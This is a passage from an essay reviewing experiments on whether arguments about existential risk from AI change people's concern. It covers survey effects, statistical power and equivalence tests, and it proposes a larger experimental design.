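Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used much shorter texts. In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, each treatment group saw five headlines with short lead texts about existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone between outlets would not affect the results.

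A headline has little room to persuade people, so the existential headlines are closer to a bare warning than anything in the other two studies, although a lead text may include a brief reason or an expert's name.

Texts that contain no argument for AI risk raised concern on at least one measure. In the first experiment, people who saw them rated AI's capability to cause existential harm 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale. In the third experiment, the increase was 0.25 points. Each increase is about 6 or 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.31 points, only about 3% of the range.

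The evidence for that last figure is weak. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many would probably produce a few false positives, so they adjusted their p-values to make the tests stricter. After the adjustment, both results on the five-point scale remained statistically significant, but the p-value for the result on the ten-point scale rose from 0.04 to 0.25, which is not significant.

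The "capability" measure is also somewhat ambiguous, because the question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone might think that AI could wipe out humanity but be fairly sure that it won't. The researchers noticed this problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. Their main text gives no estimate of how much the existential headlines changed the perceived likelihood of existential catastrophe, the measure closest to the probabilities in the AI Impacts polls.

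Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the common criticism that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. They found no consistent evidence for it. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after adjustment. In the third, the estimated effect was an increase of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. People in all the groups still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

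In the first experiment, the existential headlines also raised AI's perceived capability to cause *immediate* harms by 0.18 points, nearly two thirds of the rise for existential harm, although these headlines were only about existential threats. In the third experiment, the increase was 0.12 points, about half of the corresponding rise, but it was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment. The headlines may have partly made AI seem more dangerous in general, as one would expect from a warning that readers absorb without much detail. Readers may also have reasonably inferred that a technology able to threaten humanity could certainly spread misinformation.

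The control group saw no headlines, so the comparison includes the effect of reading about AI at all, and it does little to rule out demand effects. Hoes and Gilardi could reduce both problems by comparing the existential headlines with the headlines about AI's benefits, though the benefit headlines might themselves lower concern.

### What each comparison isolates

| Study | Comparison group | Removed by the comparison | Left in the result |
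|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and Young | Sham argument | Being asked twice, reading about AI, a mild warning | The reasons, any stronger warning, and any harm done by a bad argument |
| Hou and colleagues | Neutral articles | Being asked twice, reading about AI | The warning and the reasons |
| Hoes and Gilardi | No headlines | The survey questions | Reading about AI, the warning, and any reasons in the lead texts |

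Subtracting the effect of headlines from the effect of full articles would not show what the reasons add, because the studies measured different things. The headlines changed ratings of what AI is capable of, the articles changed views of its impact on society, and the short arguments changed estimates of the probability of extinction. The texts also ranged in length from a few lines to seven or eight pages, and people who spend half an hour on a subject may change their minds more even if the extra pages contain no better reasons.

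None of the studies tested both a bare warning and the same warning with reasons. Hoes and Gilardi could have done this by showing some participants the full articles beneath the existential headlines. They could then have measured how much the articles added to the effect of the headlines alone.

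## Machine learning researchers and others who already know the subject

The participants in those three studies were members of the public. People who build AI, or who have already heard the arguments, may react differently. Campaigners particularly want to reach these people, and the AI Safety Arguments Competition listed machine learning researchers as one of its three target audiences.

Someone could publish papers on machine learning for years and still be nearly as new to the arguments about AI's dangers as people outside the field. Of the 111 AI experts Field surveyed, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that intelligent agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running.

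### A five-minute reading for AI experts

Field's survey appears to be the only published experiment in which AI researchers read randomly assigned texts about AI risk and gave their views before and after. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and about a tenth responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale, spent up to five minutes reading one of four excerpts, and rated the statements again. Only 87 continued past the reading, so each excerpt had about 22 readers.

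Two of the texts dealt directly with the dangers of advanced AI. Stuart Russell's *Myths and Moonshine* summarised the worry that AI systems will not reliably pursue human values, and an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, described a vivid near-future scenario. The third text, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by the computer scientist Bill Joy, is a well-known warning that concentrates on technologies other than AI. The fourth was the control, a WIRED article about a way to block malicious uses of AI.

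Several of the nine statements were common objections, including that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

After reading the texts, the experts agreed slightly less that the risks are overstated and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Neither these changes nor the differences between the texts' effects were statistically significant.

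Field's texts all raised concern by about the same amount, which was close to zero. This result fits the second premise, that the best argument does little better than the others, but does not support the first, that serious texts raise concern. It cannot support the third premise either, because there was hardly any rise in concern for the topic or the arguments to have caused.

The 24 people who dropped out may also have affected the result. If some of them left because they found their excerpt ridiculous, those who remained were unusually receptive, and the average effect on experts would be even smaller than the measured one. And if more people dropped out after reading one text than another, the groups were no longer alike at the second ratings.

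### Settled worldviews or too few people

Field thinks the experts hardly changed their views because they already held one of two coherent worldviews. Some see AI as a controllable tool and tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off, and that the risks are overstated. Others see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. A short excerpt would do little to change either view, whatever it argued.

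The two groups are probably less distinct than this description suggests. Agreement that AGI is too far away to worry about correlated at 0.33 with agreement that the risks are overstated, so either answer accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. Crude five-point scales weaken any correlation, but if people had tightly organised worldviews, their answers should still be easier to predict than that.

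The experiment may also have been too small to detect a change, since a moderate effect can easily be missed in a group of 22. Field acknowledges the small sample but still treats the lack of change as support for settled worldviews. He could have tested this more directly by checking whether people with weak or mixed views changed more than people firmly in one camp, as they should have if settled worldviews explained the result.

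Lack of room on the scale explains only part of the result. Before the reading, 77% of the experts already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which left few people to convince. But 43% agreed that the risks were overstated, and the average answer to that statement was close to the middle of the scale, so it had room to move either way.

The texts may also have failed to address these readers' doubts. Before the reading, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing machine learning methods could produce it. A reader who doesn't expect AI to outperform people for a century will not be alarmed by an account of what might go wrong once it does. Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022, similarly concluded in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that believing AGI will happen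 at all seemed to be roughly a prerequisite for concern about AI risk.

Aschenbrenner argues that AGI is close, largely by extending trends in computing. Some of Field's respondents attacked that kind of reasoning, apparently after reading his excerpt. One wrote that if trends could predict the future, he would be very rich from the stock market. Another compared the reasoning to the old claim that computers will match human intelligence once a chip has as many transistors as the brain has neurons. These readers' concern may not have changed, but they had clearly considered the content of the argument and rejected it. So no change in average concern does not mean that experts ignore what a text says.

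### Liking a text and being moved by it

Field also asked people whether they found the arguments and evidence in their text plausible and convincing. Russell's essay scored highest of the four. In a 2022 pilot study, 28 machine learning researchers rated eight introductions to AI safety, including what seems to be the same essay, which scored in the middle.

The researchers in the pilot scored each item from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it. They tended to prefer technical pieces written by and for machine learning researchers, and their favourite was Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI*. Their least favourite was a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about existential risk from power-seeking AI, followed by Ajeya Cotra's essay on why it could be hard to make AI systems do what people want. The researchers often complained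 that the material was too philosophical or speculative, or that it dwelt on fears, and some asked for empirical evidence.

None of this shows which item changed their minds. Researchers can easily agree with a text that claims very little. One who thinks an AI catastrophe is absurd could give 7 out of 7 to an essay about how larger AI systems sometimes behave unexpectedly, without changing that view. The same researcher might give Carlsmith's talk a 2 but raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 3%.

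One reader of the pilot's results noted that the two least popular pieces, Cotra's and Carlsmith's, may also have been the two most direct about existential risk. If so, the researchers may have preferred the other pieces partly because those made claims that were easier to accept. The sham argument about music produced a similar mismatch in the AI Impacts polls.

The pilot did not ask about persuasion, and such a question would not have measured it well, because the same people went through all eight items in a set order. Their views after the last item would have reflected the other seven as well. The ratings are still useful for guessing whether a busy researcher will finish a text or pass it on to a colleague.

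### Whether familiarity goes with concern

Field found that, by some measures, experts who knew more about AI safety were more worried. He asked how well they knew terms such as "scalable oversight", which means keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than the people supervising them. Of those who knew this term at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

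There are reasons to doubt this. Familiarity with the terms barely correlated with agreement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (between −0.06 and 0.09, depending on the term). Some correlation would be expected even if familiarity did not cause concern, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, and the sample included safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risks as part of their work. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, a clear explanation should also have helped. Russell's excerpt did not measurably change people's views, although five minutes is a short time to learn about the subject.

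Gates's interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and had more visible effects. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and will have an incentive to avoid being switched off, then discussed the researchers' objections with them. Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work.

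These figures are much more encouraging for campaigners than Field's, but the evidence is weaker. The researchers were reporting on their own change of mind to the person who had tried to persuade them. The question also covered lasting effects in any direction, so a researcher who had found the arguments worse than expected could truthfully answer yes.

Researchers who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were somewhat more likely to accept the two arguments. Newcomers may have been more likely to report a lasting effect, but Gates says it is hard to tell. Neither a researcher's sympathy for the arguments nor their guess about when AGI would arrive predicted who would be affected.

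### Familiarity and change at the Harvard talk

Kestin and Soares found a much clearer link between familiarity and change. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the theme of his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. The audience's concern rose by about 6 points on average, but the change was very uneven.

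| Heard or read about the arguments before | People | Gave a higher probability | Gave a lower probability | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing at all before the event.)

The fall among experts comes from two of the ten, who each moved down by about one of the seven ranges on the answer sheet. None of the ten moved up, but that would happen about 8% of the time even if each expert were as likely to move up as the people who had heard a great deal. So the experts may not really differ from the next most familiar group. They also described themselves as experts on the arguments about AI risk, and may never have trained a model.

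The pattern across all the groups is harder to dismiss, because the correlation between familiarity and change in estimates was −0.38, which would rarely arise by chance. A ceiling effect does not explain it either, because the groups gave similar estimates before the talk, and those who knew the subject well had about as much room to move up as newcomers did.

But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just heard several striking arguments for the first time might decide they had known very little beforehand, while those who had learned nothing new might decide they had known a great deal. This would create some of the pattern in the table even if earlier reading had no effect on how people responded. Asking the question as people arrived would have avoided the problem.

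The groups' similar starting estimates are also puzzling. If hearing the arguments adds 12 points and the increase lasts, people who had already heard a great deal should have arrived with higher estimates than people who had heard a little. After the talk, their estimates were lower than the newcomers'. Perhaps the increase fades, or further reading includes counterarguments that cancel it. Or perhaps the groups came for different reasons. A newcomer who attends a talk about human extinction may already be unusually worried, while an expert may attend out of professional interest.

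Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could better engage with the counterarguments, such as the point that language models learn from human writing and may therefore be better at interpreting human values. This would be an effect of content, but it would have lowered concern. The experts may also have heard nothing new.

These results come from a self-selected audience. About 180 people attended, and the table includes only half of them. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, with the moderator as his co-author. But the survey was anonymous, which would have reduced the pressure to please him, and the two reported that the experts moved in the opposite direction from the one he wanted.

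Unfamiliarity with the arguments cannot be enough to make people easy to persuade, because many of Field's experts were also unfamiliar with them and hardly changed their views. The Harvard audience chose to attend and spent an hour on the subject, whereas Field's experts opened an email and read an excerpt. Either difference could explain why the experts changed their views less, and so could their professional confidence in their own judgement of AI.

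### Months of argument between forecasters

People who already know the subject may not change their minds even after much more than an hour of argument. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, specialists on threats to humanity debated for four months with "superforecasters", generalists who have been unusually accurate in forecasting competitions. Everyone had incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

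Critics thought the discussion might have been too shallow. In July 2023, Scott Alexander suggested that many of the participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and, with a dozen other questions to consider, had not had time to absorb them. The institute had already run a second, more intensive exchange in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

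The project brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists from the first tournament, all of whom had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, participants read, debated online, and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with outside experts on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

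Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Excluding one sceptic who was correcting a typing error, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

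Even the fall in the concerned group's forecasts had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six members lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after GPT-4's release. Only one cited something like a new argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

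The sceptics were exposed to the topic, and to the best arguments their opponents could offer, for far longer than the participants in any of the other studies. If thinking about AI risk reliably raised people's estimates, 80 hours of it should have had some effect. This is evidence against the first premise, at least for informed sceptics. The evidence is limited because there was no comparison group, and because the sceptics had already spent months on the subject during the first tournament, so exposure may have affected their estimates before the first measurement.

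A forecast is also an incomplete measure of concern. Many of the sceptics regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high, and one said they considered a 1% risk high. Someone like that could finish the project more worried without changing their forecast.

By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did, so misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Rosenberg and colleagues see a deeper difference in outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones. Karger and colleagues offer another explanation for the deadlock in the first tournament. Forecasters will not soon be embarrassed by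 a wrong forecast about the distant future, so they feel free to look for evidence that confirms what they already think.

Experts in other fields sometimes report changing their minds after working with an opponent. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and about 41% gave more complicated answers. But several scholars described running studies together, so they were responding to new data as well as each other's arguments.

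New data may be what the sceptical forecasters wanted too. They typically found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. One of the questions that mattered most to both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. That figure averages over both possible answers, weighted by how likely the forecasters thought each one was, so an alarming result could raise a sceptic's estimate of the risk by a much larger proportion than the average suggests. However, a tenfold rise from 0.1% would still bring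 that estimate to only 1%.

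## Whether the arguments have been shown to be equal

Field tested four excerpts on AI experts, and Wilson tested four texts mostly on strangers. Neither found a statistically significant difference between texts. A study can fail to find a difference because the difference is tiny or because too few people took part, so these results don't show that the texts work equally well.

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Chance could easily explain a non-significant difference, but the difference may still be real. Psychologists often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, reports that 108 articles in one psychology journal used the words "no effect", and that almost all of them based this conclusion on a non-significant result.

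A study's power is its probability of getting a significant result if there is a true difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Wilson had 25 readers per text. If the true effects of his texts differed by as much as he measured, a study of that size would find a significant difference only about 40% of the time. His result is therefore weak evidence that the texts work equally well.

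The smallest difference between two texts' effects that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly 2.8 × *s* × √(2/*n*). Here *n* is the number of people who read each text and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. The table applies this formula to four studies.

| Study | People per text | Standard deviation | Average result | Smallest difference it could reliably detect |
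|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, first round | 50 | 49 points (follows from the 40% average) | Awareness rose in 40% of people | 27 points |
| Wilson | 25 | 1.1 (from his published percentages) | 1.5 on a scale from −1 to 3 | 0.9 |
| Field | 22 | 0.8 (assumed) | Close to zero on a five-point scale | 0.7 |
| AI Impacts | 45 | 15 points (assumed) | Probability rose by 1.3 points | 9 points |

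The AI Impacts polls could reliably detect a difference between two arguments' effects only if it was about seven times as large as the average rise in people's estimates. If one argument had raised estimates by 4 points and another had done nothing, the polls would probably not have detected the difference.

### How large a difference Field could have missed

A 95% confidence interval is a range of values for the true difference that fit the data reasonably well, calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. Suppose two of Field's excerpts had produced exactly the same average change. With 22 readers each and a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% interval for the difference between them would still run from about −0.5 to +0.5 points.

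Half a point is a large difference on a five-point scale. The headlines that Hoes and Gilardi tested raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by only 0.25 to 0.28 points. If the true difference between two excerpts had been a quarter of a point, Field would have had about an 18% chance of detecting it. He could reliably detect a difference of 0.7 points, which is about 40% of the gap between academics and AI safety researchers on whether people overstate catastrophic risks (averages of 3.27 and 1.57).

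The standard deviation of 0.8 is an assumption, because Field reports how much answers varied before the reading but not how much the changes varied. Answers about whether the risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19 before the reading, so the changes would have a standard deviation of 0.8 if people's first and second answers correlated at about 0.77. That seems plausible for people who answered twice within minutes. If the correlation were 0.5, the smallest difference he could reliably detect would be a full point. If it were 0.9, the smallest would be 0.45 points, still well above a quarter of a point.

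Detecting a quarter-point difference with 80% power would take about 160 experts per excerpt, or 640 in total. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 87 continued past the reading. At that rate, he would have needed to email about 8,000 people to reach 640.

### Awareness after the news items

The Existential Risk Observatory's first study may have revealed large differences between items, even though its groups were small. Otto reports that the share of people whose awareness rose ranged from 26% to 64% across ten items. Some of that range must be due to chance. If every item had a true rate of 40%, results from groups of 50 would still have a standard deviation of 6.9 points, and the highest and lowest of ten groups would be about 21 points apart on average. The actual gap was 38 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 tries.

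The second study is much less clear. Its seven items averaged about 42%, so chance alone would produce a gap of about 19 points on average. The Existential Risk Observatory found a gap of about 22 points, and chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. The other two measures also look compatible with chance. Assuming that individual changes had standard deviations of 2 on the 0-to-10 rating of concern and 15 points on the probability question, chance would produce average gaps of about 0.8 and 6. The actual gaps were 0.8 and about 7.

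A chi-squared test compares all seven items, not just the highest and lowest. It gives a probability of between 4% and 12% that luck would make the awareness scores vary this much, depending on where the score for Barten and Yampolskiy's article falls between 30% and 48%. So the second study does not clearly show that the items differ, but it is not good evidence that they are equal either.

Comparing only The Economist's video (52%) with the Fox News article (about 30%) gives a p-value of about 0.025, but this overstates the evidence for a difference if the pair was chosen after seeing the results. Seven items make 21 pairs, and the most different pair could easily have a p-value that low by chance. Even ten independent tests of differences that don't exist will produce at least one "significant" result 40% of the time.

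The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. GovAI's *Appendix C* describes its use in a survey on what the public counts as AI, where the researchers ran ten tests and so used a threshold of 0.5% for each. For the Observatory's 21 pairs, the threshold would be about 0.24%, and the comparison between The Economist and Fox News does not meet it. The first study has 45 pairs, so its threshold would be 0.11%. Its most extreme pair, 64% against 26%, has a p-value of about 0.013%, well below the threshold.

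Corrections like this also reduce power. Field had six pairs of excerpts and nine statements, which makes 54 possible comparisons. If he corrected for all of them, a difference would have to be even larger than 0.7 to be significant.

The real differences in the first study may have little to do with the arguments, because the items also differed in format, country and source. Otto reports that the three videos raised estimates of the probability of extinction by 4.8 points more than the seven articles did. Since the average rise was 6.8 points, this implies a rise of about 10 points for videos and 5 for articles. Estimates also rose more among women and among people with a bachelor's degree, so two groups with different proportions of these people could have reacted differently even to the same item.

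### What it takes to show that two arguments are nearly equal

No statistical test can show that two arguments have exactly the same effect. *Making 'null effects' informative* explains that researchers would have to test the whole population to confirm a difference of zero. An equivalence test therefore needs a margin.

The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out the first argument beating the second by the margin or more, and the other checks the reverse. Both must succeed to show equivalence. This gives the same answer as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

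Lakens gives the example of a replication of a study on whether seeing organic food makes people judge others more harshly. The 89 people who had seen organic food gave an average moral judgement of 5.22 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.25 for the 95 people in the control group. The researchers had set a margin of 0.384 points. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.19 to +0.25, so they could reject any effect as large as the margin.

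With a margin of 2 percentage points, a comparison between two arguments for AI risk could come out in four ways:

- An interval from −1 to +1 would show that the arguments are nearly equal.
- An interval from 3 to 7 would show that one is better by an amount that matters.
- An interval from 0.5 to 1.5 would show that one is better, but not by enough to matter.
- An interval from −4 to +5 would settle nothing.

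Most of the comparisons between arguments for AI risk belong in the last group. Showing that two arguments differ by less than 2 points takes a surprisingly large number of people. If *m* is the margin, a study with 80% power needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × *s*² / *m*²

people per argument, assuming that the arguments really do have equal effects. A standard deviation of 15 and a margin of 2 give roughly 960. AI Impacts had about 45, enough to show only that two arguments differ by less than about 9 points.

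The required sample size depends heavily on the standard deviation, which is also an assumption. If it were 10 instead of 15, the study would need about 430 people per argument, and if it were 20, about 1,710. As a rough check, the changes in the Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares had a standard deviation of about 13 if the 29 people who moved up all moved by the same amount and the 6 who moved down each moved by 20 points. It would be somewhat higher if some people moved up much further than others.

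The same assumed standard deviation of 15 seems reasonable for the AI Impacts poll as a whole. About 455 people read real arguments, so the 95% interval for their average rise of 1.3 points runs from about −0.1 to 2.7. This fits with the roughly 100 moves up and 75 down, a difference that was also near the edge of what chance would produce. If it is unclear whether the ten arguments had any effect on average, we are unlikely to be able to rank them. Even if all eleven texts had worked equally well, the highest and lowest average changes would typically have been about 7 points apart.

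A margin of 2 points may also be too wide. The average rise was 1.3 points, so an argument with no effect would count as nearly equal to a typical one. Testing against a margin of half the average rise, 0.65 points, would require about 9,100 people per argument.

Lakens suggests that researchers with no better guide set the margin at the smallest effect their sample is large enough to detect. This default is reasonable for many psychologists but would be a poor choice here. For AI Impacts, the margin would be about 9 points, and passing the test would be almost no help in choosing which argument to use.

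Medical researchers have a better way to set the margin. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a 100-millimetre scale on which people with back pain mark their level of pain. Patients say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal" when the difference reaches 9 millimetres, so researchers treat that as the smallest difference that matters. A study of AI risk could ask people to rate their concern twice and then ask Wilson's question about whether it had changed. The margin could be the rise at which people typically begin to say they are slightly more concerned.

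### Larger studies that found little difference

Some studies of persuasion have found positive evidence that changing a text makes little difference. Hou and colleagues compared human-like and plain descriptions of AI, with about 350 people reading each kind. The Bayes factors favoured no difference on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. For the language-model texts alone, with about half as many people, they favoured no difference on only 7 of the 13.

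The researchers also asked whether the effect of human-like terms differed between language models and recommendation systems. The evidence favoured no difference on 4 measures and was inconclusive on 9. Comparing two differences takes more people than measuring one, so a study testing whether one argument works best for conservatives and another for liberals would need a larger sample.

Unlike an equivalence test, a Bayes factor can favour "no difference" simply because the researchers expected a large one. Hou and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis with narrower and wider ranges of expected effects, but they accept that the effect may be too small for their study to detect.

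*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigates why conversations with an AI chatbot reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Its two experiments, with 2,193 participants in total, removed possible causes one at a time. In the first, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. Halving the length of the chatbot's replies, presenting the conversation as a debate, or warning people that the chatbot would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

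They also explain that some of the non-significant results show little, because each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard conversation's effect. So they calculated the probability that each version kept at least half of that effect, which was 97% or higher for every version except the one without evidence. This claim is more modest than saying that the versions are equal, but it is much better supported. Someone who wants to show that the choice of argument for AI risk hardly matters could similarly try to show that even the weakest serious argument has at least half the effect of the strongest.

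In their second experiment, a single message lowered belief by about 2.8 points less than a full conversation did. The difference was not significant, but the message might have had anywhere from 58% to 101% of the conversation's effect, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the two were equally effective.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

The best test of whether the topic or the argument does most of the work would randomly assign people to the following groups.

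| Text | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| None | Measures the change from being asked twice |
| Neutral article about AI | Adds the effect of reading about AI |
| Bare warning that AI is dangerous, citing nobody | Adds the effect of the warning |
| Sham argument containing the same warning | Tests whether any text that looks like an argument would do |
| Four real arguments, each containing the same warning | Add the effect of reasons and allow comparisons between them |

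The texts should be about equally long, so that every group spends about the same time reading. The researchers could lengthen the warning with neutral material about AI that gives no reason to worry.

Some participants in every group should answer only after reading, in case asking them beforehand as well hides part of the effect of exposure. If they show the same pattern as people who answer twice, asking beforehand probably does little harm.

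The two main claims, that the arguments are nearly equal and that exposure causes most of the rise in concern, need separate tests. The researchers would test the first by comparing the arguments with one another. They would test the second by comparing the bare warning with no text and by comparing the arguments with the bare warning.

Each argument should also appear in several versions by different writers, because the effect of a single text depends on the writing as well as the argument. Suppose the effects of different versions of the same argument have a standard deviation of 2 points. With three versions, the estimated effect of that argument would have a standard error of at least 1.2 points, however many people read them. With twelve versions, this part of the error would fall to 0.6 points. Having 100 people read each of twelve versions would therefore be better than having 1,200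 people read one.

The warning and the sham need several versions too, because if the sham were a single odd text about music, the results could depend on that text. Costello and colleagues took a similar precaution by having their control group talk to the chatbot about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better companions.

Before collecting any data, the researchers should publish their margins and planned comparisons and decide how to treat people who drop out. In the second conspiracy experiment, 5.1% of people dropped out of the full conversation, compared with only 0.8% after the single message. Costello and colleagues repeated their analysis with every dropout counted as unchanged, and the large effects remained.

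A follow-up after a week or two would show whether arguments that look equal at first stay equal. Readers might forget a bare warning sooner than a reason, or they might forget the reason too and remember only that AI is supposed to be dangerous. The Observatory did not measure how long its effects lasted, though Otto cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist.

The experiment would need 9,600 participants, with 1,200 in each of the eight groups. If the standard deviation is 15 and differences between versions are negligible, each pair of equal arguments would have about a 90% chance of passing an equivalence test with a 2-point margin. The chance that all six pairs would pass is lower. In an earlier conspiracy experiment, about 78% of people returned after 12 days. A similar rate would leave about 940 people per group for the follow-up.

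This would be a large study, but Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people for their three experiments. The first session would cost roughly $15,000 if participants were paid what Wilson paid his 80 strangers, about $1.57 each.

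## Kinds of content that did change the result

The arguments in that experiment would all be about the same catastrophe, in texts of about the same length. Campaigners who test messages usually change much more than the argument, and they often report that one message clearly worked better than another. The second premise is that the best argument raises concern little more than the others do. Such results count against it only if the messages gave different reasons for concern and the tests measured concern.

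Messages can differ at four levels.

| What differs | One text | The other text |
|---|---|---|
| The harm | AI will take people's jobs | AI will wipe out humanity |
| The emotion | The dangers of AI, and nothing else | The same dangers, and what people are doing about them |
| A real incident | An AI might escape from its developers | An AI did escape, last month |
| The argument for the same harm | AI will dominate us as we dominate other animals | Events will move too fast for people to control |

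A result at one level is weak evidence about the others. For example, two arguments that AI will wipe out humanity could raise concern equally, even if a leaflet about jobs got far more signatures than a leaflet containing either argument.

### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about different harms on 1,063 people in the United States, with three short messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst.

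The method was maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages picked at random, and chose the most and least compelling of the four. This stops people from calling every message compelling, as they often do on rating scales. But the researchers describe no comparison group and no measure of concern before or after.

The simplest way to score a message is to count how often people chose it as the most compelling, subtract how often they chose it as the least, and divide by how often it appeared. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores average about zero however persuasive the messages are. If all 18 messages made people more willing to act, the weakest by 10 points and the strongest by 12, the weakest would still come last with a negative score. The gaps between scores are also a poor measure of how much the messages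 differ in persuasiveness, because a message that everyone found very slightly better than its rivals would be chosen as the most compelling every time.

Existential risk could therefore come last and still persuade people. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that it is "not an effective theme for engaging the public", but their test can only show that it was less compelling than the alternatives. They also say in their abstract that it did worst across all demographics, but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second worst in some other groups.

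Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so its score should be fairly precise. The theme scores are less reliable, because three messages are a small sample of what someone might say about a subject. One of the mental health messages was "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It scored so low that it pulled down the score for the whole theme, which would otherwise have been about zero.

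The people who wrote the messages, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, also argue that campaigns should start from harms such as lost jobs. They hope the resulting pressure will lead to safety testing and independent audits, which would reduce catastrophic risks too. Someone who believed in warning people about extinction might have written three better warnings, though this does not invalidate the respondents' choices.

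Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored better than those about existential risk, even though helping people build such weapons is one way AI could cause a catastrophe. So a dislike of catastrophe doesn't explain the whole ranking either. The argument closest to this theme, "Catastrophic tools", was also among the three that raised probabilities most in the AI Impacts polls.

### Whether mobilising people means worrying them

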